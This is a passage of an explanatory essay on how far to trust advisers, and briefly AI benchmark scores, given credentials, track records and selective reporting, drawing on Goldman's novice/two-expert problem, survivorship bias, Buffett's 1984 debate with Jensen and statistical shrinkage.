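# How far to trust an adviser or an AI system on the evidence of success, credentials and test scores

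## Judging advice you cannot check

People make many of their most important decisions on advice they cannot check. A patient lacks the training to verify a diagnosis, and an investor rarely has time to redo an analyst's work, so both judge the adviser by past successes, degrees, reputation and apparent intelligence. Users of AI systems are in much the same position, but they rely on benchmark scores (results on a fixed set of tasks) instead of degrees. The problem is at least as old as Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

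On 27 January 2019, viewers of a German talk show had to judge between two professors who disagreed about nitrogen oxides, which are gases in diesel exhaust. The legal limit in the European Union was 40 micrograms per cubic metre of air, and Germans were debating whether to ban diesel cars from cities to meet it. The German Society for Pneumology, an association of lung specialists, had drawn on about 400 papers to argue that even concentrations below the limit harm old and ill people. Dieter Köhler, a chest physician, had published a reply with 113 co-signatories, most of them doctors. He argued that smokers inhale a million times the concentration and would be dead within months if the official view were right, and that the epidemiologists had confused correlation with causation. Heinz-Erich Wichmann, one of those epidemiologists, answered awkwardly, with numbers and references to many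 studies. Grundmann, who uses the broadcast as his test case in *Experts*, a survey chapter on expertise, reports that it baffled the audience and that Köhler argued slightly more convincingly.

### The novice/two-expert problem

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, named this situation the novice/two-expert problem, and philosophers still use the name. Two people who claim expertise give incompatible answers, and the listener has no opinions of his own in the field, or none he trusts enough to use. So he cannot rate the experts as a chemist might rate another chemist, by comparing their answers with his own. A general readiness to believe what people say does not help him either, because he cannot believe both. The philosopher John Hardwig had concluded that a layperson's trust in experts is therefore blind. Goldman thought this conclusion too hasty, because a listener who lacks an expert's reasons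 for a conclusion may still have reasons to think that one expert's case is better than the other's. He looked for such reasons in the arguments, agreement by other experts, appraisals and credentials, interests and biases, and track record.

Most listeners start with the arguments. A novice usually cannot check the premises or judge how well they support the conclusion, but he can watch how the experts answer each other. If one expert rebuts every point and her opponent leaves objections unanswered, Goldman takes this as an inconclusive sign that she knows more. He gives less weight to speed and polish, which coached witnesses also have. Grundmann gives hardly any weight to how well someone debates, since a quack may do it as well as a real expert or better. The talk show supports his view, because Köhler's comparison with smokers was quick and easy to follow, but a viewer could not tell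 whether it was sound.

Counting heads looks safer, and Köhler had his 113 signatures. How much they add depends on how the signatories came to agree, which Goldman shows with a short piece of probability. Let H be the claim in dispute and X an expert who believes it. The weight of X's belief as evidence is the ratio

P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false).

A second expert, Y, who agrees with X multiplies that ratio by

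P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

If Y follows X blindly, he is certain to agree with her whether H is true or false, so his agreement adds nothing. It also adds nothing if he follows her only 80% or 40% of the time, so long as he is as likely to follow her when she is wrong as when she is right. If each expert accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and the listener starts at even odds, one expert's acceptance of H raises its probability to 80%. A second expert who reached the same view independently raises it to 94%, while any number of followers would leave it at 80%. Y's agreement can still add something without full independence, provided he would sometimes have caught X's mistake. A doctor's signature on Köhler's reply adds weight if the doctor worked through the epidemiology but none if the doctor relied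 on a colleague's name, and readers cannot tell which happened from the list of signatures.

Goldman treats degrees, posts and professional licences as another kind of agreement, because the people who award them confirm that the candidate has mastered the methods and facts they regard as basic. Credentials gave no reason to trust one man on the talk show over the other, since both were professors.

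An adviser's interests are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which Mark Friedberg and colleagues found that 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap could arise without anyone lying, because companies may pay for studies of drugs they already expect to do well, or leave poor results unpublished. Whichever explanation is right, a reader has reason to discount a company-sponsored report.

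Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best source of evidence, because even in a field he does not know, he can check some answers later. Few people can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. Similarly, a customer who has no idea what is wrong with an air conditioner can see that it runs again after a repair, and a technician who repeatedly picks the right remedy out of very many possible ones is unlikely to be guessing. Often, though, the novice cannot get hold of the record (a juror, for example, cannot look one up), and even when he can, he may mistake luck for skill.

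A *proxy* is something observable, such as a degree or a score, that people use in place of a quality they cannot observe directly. Here that quality is judgement, the ability to reach correct and well-calibrated conclusions on questions whose answers are not yet known. Performance in debate, the number of supporters, credentials and sources of funding are all proxies for judgement. An argument that listeners can follow for themselves is not a proxy, because it bears on the question directly. A full track record, including failures, is a sample of the adviser's judgement, but a novice usually sees only a few known successes, which are another proxy.

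### Ability, calibration and honesty

A reliable adviser needs ability in the field, calibration, and honesty or at least interests that match the listener's. Advisers are calibrated when their stated confidence matches their accuracy, so that 70% of the claims they make with 70% confidence come true. Able people can be poorly calibrated. A surgeon might succeed in 80% of her operations, more than any of her colleagues, but tell patients they have a 95% chance of success. Those patients would then overestimate the benefit of surgery when deciding whether to have it.

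Nearly everything on Goldman's list concerns ability, so a listener who relies on degrees and reputation learns something about an adviser's ability but very little about honesty or calibration. Credentials certify a command of methods, and fluent rebuttals suggest familiarity with the material. Agreement among colleagues is evidence that a conclusion is right, but it doesn't show whether the adviser would distort the truth for a client. The exception is the adviser's interests, which bear only on honesty. Grundmann therefore separates honesty from expertise. Signs of fraud, bias or a vested interest are grounds for not following even a real expert, but their absence is no evidence of expertise, since plenty of honest and impartial people know nothing about nitrogen oxides. Only a track record bears on calibration, and only if the adviser stated a degree of confidence each time and somebody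 wrote it down.

### How proxies mislead

The *validity* of a proxy is how well it tracks what people take it to measure. It is often given as a correlation between 0 and 1. If doctors with high exam marks diagnosed no better than doctors with low ones, the marks would have a validity of 0 for diagnosis, even if they were useful for other purposes.

Even a proxy with fair validity can be a poor guide when the quality is rare. The share of the whole pool that has the quality is called the *base rate*. Suppose the base rate of skill among stock-pickers is 5 in 100, and 80% of the skilled and 20% of the unskilled have a good reputation. Then, out of 100 pickers, 4 skilled and 19 unskilled ones have a good reputation, so a client who hires one of these 23 at random has about a 17% chance of getting a skilled one.

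*Regression to the mean* is the tendency for results to be less extreme after an extreme one that was partly luck. For example, the pupil who comes top in one test usually comes somewhat lower in the next, even though they have forgotten nothing.

*Survivorship bias* is the error of drawing conclusions from the cases that passed a selection without accounting for those that failed it. The standard example comes from the statistician Abraham Wald's Second World War memoranda on bomber damage, reprinted as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980). In a mission Wald invented as an illustration, 359 of 400 planes return with 202 hits between them, 78 on the fuselage and only 39 on the engines. The engines make up 26.9% of the surface but have only 19.3% of the hits, so if enemy fire lands evenly, the missing engine hits are on the planes that did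 not return. Someone who looked only at the returned planes would worry about the fuselage instead.

Wald could put numbers on this. Let q be the chance that a plane survives one hit, and assume that earlier hits do not weaken it and that only hits bring planes down. A plane with two hits then gets home with probability q², so the 29 that returned with two hits stand for 29/q² that took two. Adding up such terms for every number of hits must give the 160 planes that did not return unscathed:

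68/q + 29/q² + 12/q³ + 10/q⁴ = 160,

which makes q about 0.85. For a particular part, Wald multiplies 0.85 by the part's share of the observed hits and divides by its share of the surface. The result is 0.61 for the engines and 0.95 for the fuselage: a single hit on an engine downs the plane 39% of the time, and one on the fuselage 5%. Popular versions add a scene in which Wald stops the generals from armouring the wrong parts. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found very little evidence for the scene, apart from a later remark by Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits.

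These errors can all occur without anyone gaming the proxy. When people do game it, *Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, applies: a proxy tends to stop tracking the quality once it brings rewards. Schools funded according to exam results start teaching to the exam. An expert witness's confident manner is worth least as evidence where lawyers pay most for it, a point Goldman takes from the legal scholar Scott Brewer. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, describes how industry campaigns against unwelcome science have recruited researchers with excellent credentials, including a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, and have set up their own institutions and prizes.

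### The objection that novices cannot apply the criteria

Levy accepts that Goldman's criteria suit the task of telling reliable experts from unreliable ones, but objects that novices lack the expertise to apply them well. Agreement among experts counts only to the extent that they are independent, yet scientists constantly and rightly rely on one another. A biologist relies on the theory of evolution without being a specialist in it, and co-authors often could not repeat each other's part of the work. Telling this healthy reliance from herding requires knowledge of the field. Climate contrarians exploit this difficulty when they dismiss the consensus as groupthink. If accused of bias, they can reply that academic scientists have interests too, since they want grants and prestige. Even a mechanic's track record is hard for a customer to judge fully, because a driver can feel that the new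 brake pads work but cannot tell whether the old ones needed replacing.

Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when an expert passes judgement in a field outside her own, and they treat such judgements as unreliable. Levy thinks a novice who adjudicates between experts does the same thing with less training. He thinks people who apply the criteria are really extending trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities trusts the professor, and someone who trusts a contrarian broadcaster trusts its guests, though both may have checked equally carefully. More checking would not help the person who began with bad sources. Levy would rather improve the conditions under which people trust. When societies grew too large and anonymous for buyers to know their sellers, regulation, trade associations and stock exchanges partly replaced personal reputation. He wants equivalents for information,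 so that reliable news sources reach more people and genuine experts stand out more than charlatans. He admits that giving governments or companies the power to arrange this is dangerous.

The objection is strong for the disputes Levy has most in mind, which persist because somebody works to keep them confused. Many choices between advisers are not like that, and he grants that a reminder to look at credentials or funding sometimes helps. It would have helped in Germany. Grundmann points out that a viewer who spent a few minutes on Wikipedia would have found that Köhler directed a hospital and had written a textbook on lung medicine but had never done research on nitrogen oxides. The viewer would also have found that Wichmann was researching their toxic effects and that the overwhelming majority of scientific experts shared his view. Levy could reply that this works only for viewers who already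 trust Wikipedia and organised science. Grundmann partly concedes this, since the layperson he describes starts by trusting science as an institution that selects competent people, and withdraws that trust on learning that fraud or political control has corrupted the selection. Checking credentials would do a good deal for a viewer who was merely baffled, as most of the audience seems to have been, but nothing for one convinced that the whole field is corrupt.

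### What a novice can still do

Köhler was a professor and a chest physician, but both credentials were too broad for a dispute about the epidemiology of one group of gases. A novice therefore does well to ask first whether each adviser has worked on the question itself, and then what the other people who work on it think. A near-consensus among them deserves a lot of weight, but a modest majority deserves much less because, as Goldman warns, a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent of one another. If only one side has a financial stake, that is a reason to lean towards the other. It is better to ignore how fluently each adviser argues.

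The novice can also ask for claims that he will be able to check later. A mechanic can say which noise will stop after the repair, and a forecaster can give a date and a probability. Their answers begin a record that gives evidence of calibration as well as ability, though it helps only with decisions that can wait or that recur. The novice doesn't have to do this for every adviser. Goldman argues that an expert whose record he has verified can vouch for others, and has probably passed on some of her competence to the people she trained. How much depends on how well she teaches and how strictly she certifies her students, so an adviser's training is worth asking about too.

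## Counting the failures you were not shown

Clients rarely come across advisers at random. A newspaper interviews the fund manager who foresaw the last crash, an investment firm advertises its best fund, and a friend recommends the diet that worked for him. The client sees a success but not the *denominator*, the number of people, attempts or runs from which it came. The newspaper picked one person out of many, and the firm picked one of its own records. The friend didn't choose his example from a set, but the people who gave up the diet don't talk about it. Each kind of selection distorts the evidence differently and needs a different correction.

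### Winners from a large pool

Suppose that 10,000 advisers each make ten yes-or-no calls. One in a hundred is skilled and gets 70% of calls right, while the rest are guessing and get 50%. A skilled adviser has a 2.8% chance of calling all ten correctly (0.7 multiplied by itself ten times), and a guesser has one chance in 1,024. The expected number of perfect records (calculated) is

100 × 0.028 + 9,900 × 1/1,024 ≈ 2.8 + 9.7 = 12.5.

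About 12 advisers have perfect records, and only 23% of them are skilled. An adviser hired at random from this group has about a 55% chance of getting the next call right.

Perfect records come from guessers 77% of the time, and the client needs this figure to judge such an adviser. The adviser may point out, correctly, that a guesser has only one chance in 1,024 of doing what he did, but that is the share of guessers who produce perfect records.

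This result depends on the base rate of skill. If 10% of the advisers were skilled instead of 1%, a perfect record would mean a 76% chance of skill, and if only one in a thousand were, it would mean 3%. The size of the pool does not affect these percentages. A pool of 1,000 advisers with the same mixture would yield only one or two perfect records, but each would still have a 23% chance of belonging to a skilled adviser. A client who picked one adviser at random before the first call, then watched him get all ten right, should also put his chance of skill at 23%. The other advisers' failures matter because we can estimate the base rate from them. If a profession produces hardly more perfect records than coin flips would, few of its members can have much skill. Fifteen correct calls in a row would raise the chance of skill to 61%, but a pool of 10,000 would contain, on average, fewer than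 one adviser with that record.

Failures can go unseen even when nobody means to hide them. The parapsychologist Joseph Banks Rhine tested hundreds of people on guessing hidden cards and believed that a few had extrasensory perception, because chance was so unlikely to produce their scores. His critics replied that his calculation left out the subjects he had rejected after poor early scores. Martin Gardner, in *Fads and Fallacies in the Name of Science*, imagined a hundred psychology professors repeating the work. They would give up as they found nothing, until only one remained, whose subject had scored well in six or seven sessions in a row. That professor would write an enthusiastic paper without knowing about the other ninety-nine experiments.

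### The best of several records

A single adviser can also build up several track records and show only the best. Suppose a firm runs one model portfolio that makes ten calls, and at least eight turn out right. A skilled adviser does that well 38% of the time and a guesser 5.5% of the time, so the result favours skill by 7 to 1. A client who began by thinking skill and guessing equally likely should now be 87% confident that the adviser is skilled.

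If the firm ran ten such portfolios and shows only the best one, the client has to compare different probabilities. A guesser has a 94.5% chance of falling short with any one portfolio, so the chance that at least one of his ten succeeds is

1 − 0.945¹⁰ ≈ 43%.

A skilled adviser has a 99% chance of having a good portfolio to show. That is now only 2.3 times an unskilled adviser's chance (calculated), so the client should be 70% confident that the adviser is skilled. With fifty portfolios, almost every adviser, skilled or not, would have a good one to show, and the ratio would fall to 1.06 to 1. The same arithmetic applies to an AI system's published score if the developer tested ten versions and reported the best.

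Here the missing failures are more useful to the client than those of rival advisers, because they are evidence about the person he is thinking of hiring. If all ten portfolios together made 100 calls and got 55 right, that total is about 88 times as likely from a guesser as from someone who is right 70% of the time (calculated), so the full record would reverse the impression given by the best portfolio alone. If an adviser won't say how many records he kept, the client can't tell whether the evidence favours skill by 7 to 1 or by only 1.06 to 1.

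### Methods whose failed users have vanished

People also give credit to methods, and judging a method requires counting everyone who tried it. Jerker Denrell, who studies how organisations learn, argued in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) that anyone who learns from existing companies is learning from survivors. This bias most favours risky practices, which can look good among survivors even if they have no relation to performance across all companies, including those that failed.

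Suppose 100 cautious firms each earn 5%, while half of 100 bold firms earn 25% and the other half lose 15%. Both groups average 5%. If the firms that lost money close, a researcher who surveys the rest will find 50 bold firms earning 25% and 100 cautious ones earning 5%, and may well recommend boldness.

Denrell had the idea at a seminar on people who had founded several companies, according to Krakovsky's (2004) profile for Stanford's business school. The speaker said these founders were unusually persistent and could win support for projects that most people doubted. Denrell thought failing spectacularly would take the same traits, since a bad project costs most when its founder refuses to give up and persuades others to fund it. Information about such failures is scarce because unsuccessful companies close or change course, and employers get rid of managers whose risks went wrong. When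 Denrell asked some experts on "best practices" whether they had also looked at failures, they said no, because they were interested in success.

Investment funds are one of the few areas where researchers have measured the distortion. Investment companies close their worst funds or merge them into better ones, so a database that lists only surviving funds leaves out many of the poor returns. In 1996 Edwin Elton, Martin Gruber and Christopher Blake avoided this by following every fund in their sample that existed at the end of 1976, whatever became of it later. They compared the survivors' average risk-adjusted return with the average for all the funds, and put the bias across the American mutual fund industry at 0.9% a year. It was larger among small funds, presumably because more of them close or merge. A bias of 0.9 percentage points would make funds that trailed the market by 0.5 points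 a year appear to beat it by 0.4 points.

Including closed funds in the comparison does not protect buyers from every misleading claim. If 64 of 100 funds close and the 25 best are all among the 36 that remain, then 25 of those 36 (69%) can truthfully advertise a place in the top quarter of the original hundred, which is of little use to a buyer choosing among them.

Business books are a harder case, because their authors choose successful companies and then look for the reasons. *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance* (Rosenzweig, 2007) tracks how the companies in several bestsellers did afterwards. For *In Search of Excellence* (1982), the consultants Tom Peters and Robert Waterman picked 43 excellent American companies and identified eight practices the companies seemed to share, such as staying close to the customer. Over the next five years, only a third of the companies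 grew faster than the stock market, and of the 35 with available data, 30 became less profitable.

Jim Collins and Jerry Porras saw that Peters and Waterman had no comparison group. For *Built to Last* (1994), they paired each of 18 outstanding companies with a respectable competitor, such as Boeing with McDonnell Douglas. Even so, more than half of the 18 underperformed the market over the following five years, and profitability fell at eleven and rose at five.

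Rosenzweig thinks the comparison companies solved only half the problem. Collins and Porras still took much of their evidence from press articles and retrospective interviews, which suffer from the *halo effect*, the tendency to infer specific virtues from a good general impression. When a company is making money, people say that its leader has vision and its culture is strong. In an experiment, the psychologist Barry Staw told some groups that they had performed well and others that they had performed badly, although both had done about equally well. The groups told they had performed well remembered more cohesion and better communication. Collins and Porras consulted more than 3,000 documents, but reading more documents doesn't correct this bias if knowledge of the results influenced what the documents say.

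The later declines are weaker evidence than they may seem. Rosenzweig grants that even the best companies could be expected to regress somewhat toward the mean. The stock market comparison is also harsh, because investors who already admired these companies would have bid up their shares. But the declines do undermine the promise of a blueprint for lasting success. To learn whether a strong culture helps, a researcher would have to measure it before knowing which companies prospered, and include the ones that did not.

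Selected examples seem to mislead people even when they know about the selection. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) asked 1,317 people to bet on whether a college graduate or a dropout was more likely to have founded a billion-dollar company. Some participants first saw five successful founders who had graduated, and others saw five who had dropped out. Both groups saw the same companies, including Facebook and Spotify, because each company had both a graduate and a dropout among its founders. All of these participants confirmed they understood that the experimenters had chosen the examples for the founders' education. Yet 87% of those shown graduates bet on the graduate, compared with 32% of those shown dropouts and 47% of those shown no examples.

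The bets alone might exaggerate the effect, because participants had to choose one founder or the other, and someone with no opinion loses nothing by following a weak hint. But most participants did not treat the examples as a weak hint, since 85% of those who saw graduates and 78% of those who saw dropouts said they were at least fairly confident.

Lifchits and colleagues also describe an exception, in which successes alone are enough. By Bayes' theorem,

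P(success, given the trait) / P(success) = P(trait, given success) / P(trait).

If 30% of all highly successful founders had dropped out of college but only 15% of founders in general had, dropouts would succeed at twice the average rate (the percentages are invented). A researcher could calculate this without tracing any failed companies. She couldn't do it from five hand-picked founders, because she would need a representative sample of the successful ones and the percentage of dropouts among all founders.

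### Buffett, Jensen and the coin-flippers

The best-known argument about counting failures as well as successes took place at Columbia University on 17 May 1984, at an event for the fiftieth anniversary of *Security Analysis*. In that textbook, Benjamin Graham and David Dodd taught investors to buy shares priced well below the value of the underlying business. Michael Jensen, a finance professor at the University of Rochester, defended the *efficient-market hypothesis*, the idea that share prices already reflect the available information, so nobody can expect to beat the market by picking shares. Warren Buffett, Graham's former student and employee, had beaten the market for decades.

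Jensen thought that investors like Buffett had been lucky. According to *Buffets alpha* (2015), he said that if he surveyed a field of untalented analysts who did nothing but flip coins, he would expect some to throw ten heads in a row. No copy of the speech seems to survive online, according to The Reformed Broker's *That time Buffett smashed the Efficient Market Hypothesis*, and accounts differ. In *A glimpse at my book*, the newsletter writer Porter Stansberry has Jensen imagining everyone in America flipping a coin each evening for a year, with a few people calling every flip, or nearly every flip, correctly. Luck would be very unlikely to produce a perfect year, since even among 225 million people, fewer than one on average would still have a perfect record after 28 evenings (calculated).

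Buffett accepted the statistics. Fortune's *The 1975 Buffett memo that saved WaPo's pension* (2013) reports that he had used the same comparison in a 1975 memo about the Washington Post's pension fund. Among 1,000 "coin managers", he wrote, about 31 would have perfect records after five flips. At Columbia he raised the number to 225 million Americans. He said about 215 of them would call twenty flips correctly and might then write books about their technique, and that orangutans would do just as well.

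Buffett's reply to Jensen, printed in Columbia Business School's *Superinvestors Graham and Doddsville*, was about where the winners came from. If 40 of the 215 winning orangutans lived in one zoo in Omaha, anyone would want to know what the keeper fed them. Buffett presented nine successful investment records and traced them to one "intellectual village", the school of Graham and Dodd. He set two conditions for taking these records seriously. First, he had to have identified the investors as superior before the results came in, and he told his audience to stop reading if he had merely searched thousands of records for a few good ones. He said he had picked out the last of them more than fifteen years earlier. Second, the investors had to have made their own decisions instead of copying one lucky caller. He said the portfolios he compared hardly overlapped.

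Both conditions are the right ones, but the nine records meet them unequally. The Sequoia Fund does best. When Buffett closed his own partnership, he recommended only one manager to his partners, Bill Ruane, and said that beating the market by four points a year would be a solid result. From July 1970 to early 1984, Ruane's fund returned 17.2% a year after its fee, against 10.0% for the Standard & Poor's 500 index. Here Buffett named one person in advance, to people with money at stake, and gave a standard for judging him. (The fund trailed the index in each of its first four calendar years, so an impatient client would have drawn the opposite conclusion.)

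Buffett also had one group with a known denominator. Four junior employees worked at Graham's investment firm between 1954 and 1956, and he could trace the later records of three:

| Investor | Period | Return per year, before the manager's share | Market index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walter Schloss | 1956–1984 | 21.3% | 8.4% |
| Tom Knapp's firm, Tweedy, Browne | 1968–1983 | 20.0% | 7.0% |
| Warren Buffett | 1957–1969 | 29.5% | 7.4% |

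If we count the fourth man as a failure, and luck alone gave each of the four a one in ten chance of such a record, three or more successes would occur in about one in 270 such groups (calculated). But nobody would have asked about Graham's junior staff in 1984 if Buffett had not become famous, so his record prompted the question and should not also count as a result. Without him there are two successes out of three, which luck would produce in about one in 36 groups. That still favours Buffett's side, but less strongly, because Wall Street had many small offices in the 1950s and luck could have produced such a result in some of them.

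The orangutan argument depends on the size of the zoo. If it housed 1,000 animals, chance would give it about 0.001 winners, and 40 would be astonishing. The number of Graham's followers is harder to measure, because he taught for years and his book found readers far beyond his classes. If we count everyone who tried to invest his way, and if each had one chance in 1,024 of an excellent record through luck, then about 9,200 followers would be enough to produce nine such records (calculated). Buffett answers that he chose the nine without hindsight, but for most of them the audience had to take his word for when he chose them and that he had not also admired others who did badly. Stansberry counts the lack of losers in the group's favour, but without a list from the time, it is also a reason to ask how Buffett chose the group.

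Even if Buffett is right about the dates, the way he chose the nine makes it hard to credit Graham for their success. In the passage Stansberry quotes, Buffett says he chose them for how they made investment decisions, but also that he knew something of their intellect, character and temperament. Someone good at spotting talent could have picked successful investors from any school. The records are therefore better evidence that investing skill exists, which Jensen doubted, than that Graham's method produced it.

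Results after 1984 are a fresh test because Buffett had already published his list by then. Joe Carlen, Graham's biographer, judged in 2012 that five of the seven individual investors had continued to excel, though usually by less than before. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since if each investor had an even chance of continuing to excel, five or more of the seven would do so 23% of the time (calculated). Testing whether successful funds in general stay successful would take many more records.

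### Why the longest survivors may not be the best

*When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) shows that the longest survivors may not be the most skilled, even when selection removes only the worst performers. In the paper's simulation, each of 50 firms has a performance equal to its skill, which is 1 or 0 with equal probability, plus luck. In every round, the worst 10% of firms close and new ones replace them. Each firm keeps the luck it started with, as a company might if it won a lucrative contract in its first year.

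How the share of skilled firms among the survivors changes over time depends on how extreme luck can be. If luck follows the normal bell curve, the share rises steadily. If it follows a *long-tailed* distribution, in which huge strokes of luck are rare but not negligible, the share rises at first and then falls back towards 50%, so firms that have survived 100 rounds are less likely to be skilled than firms that have survived 20.

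The reason is that the bar for survival keeps rising. Let S(x) be the chance that a firm's luck exceeds x. With the bar at c, an unskilled firm needs luck above c, and a skilled one needs luck above c − 1. The skilled share of the survivors is therefore

S(c − 1) / (S(c − 1) + S(c)).

The next table gives this share, calculated for the two distributions that Denrell and his co-authors used in the simulation. The long-tailed one is the t-distribution with one degree of freedom.

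| Bar for survival | Skilled share, normal luck | Skilled share, long-tailed luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 67% |
| 2 | 87% | 63% |
| 3 | 94% | 59% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 53% |

If luck is normally distributed, a firm almost never reaches 10, and needing only 9 of that from luck is an enormous advantage. If luck is long-tailed, a firm lucky enough to get 9 will quite probably get 10 as well, so its skill hardly matters.

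The paradox disappears if firms draw new luck in every round. Each round is then a separate test, and later rounds don't erase the evidence of skill from passing the early, moderate ones. Denrell and colleagues prove that the share of skilled firms then rises in every round, for any continuous distribution of luck. They also simulate an intermediate case, in which luck accumulates from year to year. In that case, the share of skilled firms eventually falls if selection is severe enough.

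A long record counts in favour of an adviser who has made fifty unrelated calls, because he is closer to the case of fresh luck. It adds little for an adviser who made one spectacular call early on and has since relied on the clients and capital it brought him. He is closer to the case of lasting luck, and a less impressive competitor may be a better choice. The difference matters most to clients who want to copy a firm's methods or hear its views on something new. An investor who only wants a share of the profits may not care, because in the model a lucky firm goes on performing well.

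### Failures can be cherry-picked too

Someone who has learned to distrust success stories may be too easily impressed by a list of failures. An adviser who is right 90% of the time will make about ten mistakes in 100 calls, which is enough for a damaging article. Someone who decides by coin flip between two options will make about ten in 20 calls. The two lists of mistakes could look the same, and a reader could tell them apart only by knowing how many calls each person made.

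The choice of period can mislead as much as the choice of cases. Stansberry, writing in 2015, says that Buffett's investment portfolio returned more than 20% a year for 35 years but only around 6% a year since 2000. A critic could make Buffett look mediocre by quoting only the second figure, and an admirer could leave out the weaker years by stopping in 2000. Stansberry gives both figures, so readers can see that the result depends on the dates. It may be reasonable for an adviser's defenders to set aside his early mistakes because he has since changed his methods, but they then have to set aside his early successes as well.

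Counterexamples need similar care. Denrell answers the advice to focus on one core business by pointing to Kodak and Xerox, which had focused and did badly. These two cases refute the claim that focus guarantees success, but they give no reason to think that focus is harmful. Finding out whether it is would require comparing the success rates of focused and unfocused companies.

The halo effect also works in reverse. In February 2005 *Fortune* ranked Dell first among the world's most admired companies, and two years later commentators were blaming its slump on complacency. Rosenzweig points out that Dell's managers had expected their lead to shrink and had moved into printers, storage and televisions. He suspects the press would have called them arrogant if they had gone into software or consulting and failed.

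A failed forecast is not necessarily a mistake. About three in ten of a well-calibrated adviser's 70% forecasts will fail, and a critic could publish those as a list of errors. A fair critic scores every forecast from a stated period, or a random sample of them, and reports the confidence given for each.

### Asking for the denominator

A client can recover much of the missing information by asking how he came to hear of this adviser. If he found the adviser through a journalist or a ranking, he needs a rough idea of how many other advisers could have been featured instead, and how common real skill is among them. Even without exact figures, he can test whether the answer matters. If 5,000 advisers each made ten calls by flipping a coin, about five would get all ten right, so one perfect record in a trade of that size is no reason to think that anyone in it is skilled.

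The client should ask the adviser how many funds, portfolios or sets of forecasts he has run, including closed ones, and when he decided which one to show. A document dated before the results is better evidence than the adviser's word. If the adviser can't or won't say, the client can repeat the calculation assuming ten records, then fifty, to see how quickly the evidence weakens.

To judge a method, it helps to know how many people started it and what became of those who stopped. If some of them can't be traced, the client can count them all as failures, as with the fourth junior at Graham's firm, and see whether the method still looks good. If nobody followed the people who stopped, he can ask how common the supposed secret of success is among everyone who tried. For example, getting up early doesn't explain why some founders succeeded if those who failed got up just as early.

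The same questions apply to an adviser's critics. They should be able to say how many calls they looked through to find the bad ones, and whether they had already seen the results when they chose which period to examine.

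## Telling skill from luck and risk in a record

A client who has an adviser's whole record, including failures, still has to work out how much of it reflects skill. Some of the good results were luck, and others came from risks that happened to pay off. Correcting for luck is fairly simple if the luck averages out over time. It is harder when early luck leads to later success, because the person with the best record may then be a worse choice than the runner-up.

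### Shrinking a record towards the average

Statisticians correct for luck by *shrinkage*, which moves a result part of the way back towards the average for the group:

expected skill = group average + consistency × (result − group average).

Consistency is the share of the variance in results that comes from differences in skill. At 0, luck explains all the differences, and the best guess about anyone is the group average. At 1, the client can treat every result as an accurate measure of skill.

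Suppose that stock-pickers get 52% of their calls right on average, and that their true hit rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. One of them has got 18 out of 25 right, or 72%. Luck in 25 yes-or-no calls has a variance of about 0.25/25 = 0.01, and skill has a variance of 0.05² = 0.0025. Consistency is therefore 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.01) = 0.2, and the client should expect a future hit rate of 52 + 0.2 × 20 = 56%. The same 72% deserves more trust if it comes from a longer record (calculated):

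| Calls in the record | Consistency | Expected future hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2 | 56% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 400 | 0.8 | 68% |

Shrinkage can also reverse a ranking. An adviser who got 62% right over 400 calls has an expected hit rate of 60%, so he is a better choice than the one who got 72% right over 25 calls.

A client rarely knows how much true skill varies, but he can estimate consistency from the records of a whole group. He correlates the advisers' hit rates on their odd-numbered calls with their hit rates on the even-numbered ones, which gives the consistency of a record half as long as the full one. He also has to choose the group sensibly. If specialists do better than generalists, he should shrink a specialist's record towards the specialists' average.

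### How many calls it takes

The client may want a yes-or-no answer instead, for example whether an adviser has a true hit rate of 60% or is just guessing. Suppose he is willing to accept a guesser 5% of the time (a one-sided 5% level) and wants to recognise a real 60% adviser 80% of the time (80% power). The number of calls he needs is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 150,

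where 1.645 and 0.842 are the numbers of standard deviations that cut off 5% and 20% of a normal curve. In practice he would accept anyone with at least 86 correct calls out of 150. By the same formula, about 37 calls are enough to tell a 70% adviser from a guesser, but a 55% adviser needs more than 600 (calculated).

Few advisers have records that long. A forecaster who makes one call a month needs twelve and a half years to reach 150. The formula also assumes that the calls are independent, and ten recommendations to buy technology shares before the same boom are closer to one call than to ten. As with perfect records, passing the test means little if skill is rare. If one adviser in a hundred has a 60% hit rate and the rest guess, 15% of those who pass are skilled (calculated).

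### Good decisions with bad results

With so few results to go on, it makes sense to look at how the adviser reached his decisions, but this is hard to judge fairly once you know the results. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, along with what happened afterwards. In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients but offers the others less pain and a longer life. Students rated such decisions more highly when they turned out well, and were more willing to let the person decide on their behalf. The outcome affected their judgments even though they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had. The students Baron and Hershey asked said that outcomes shouldn't count.

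Outcomes should count for something when the client can't see what the adviser knew. Suppose good surgeons lose 8% of patients in an operation and bad ones lose 16%. One death doubles the odds that the surgeon is a bad one, while one survival lowers them by only 9%. The students in Baron and Hershey's experiments could already judge the decision directly, so they were wrong to treat the result as evidence about it. A client can partly avoid this mistake by asking for the adviser's reasons in writing and judging them before the result comes in.

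### Risks that look like skill

An adviser's results also depend on how much risk he takes. In 1991 the organisation theorist James March used a model to show that the more competitors a contest has, the more likely the winner is to be someone whose results vary widely, even if those results are poor on average.

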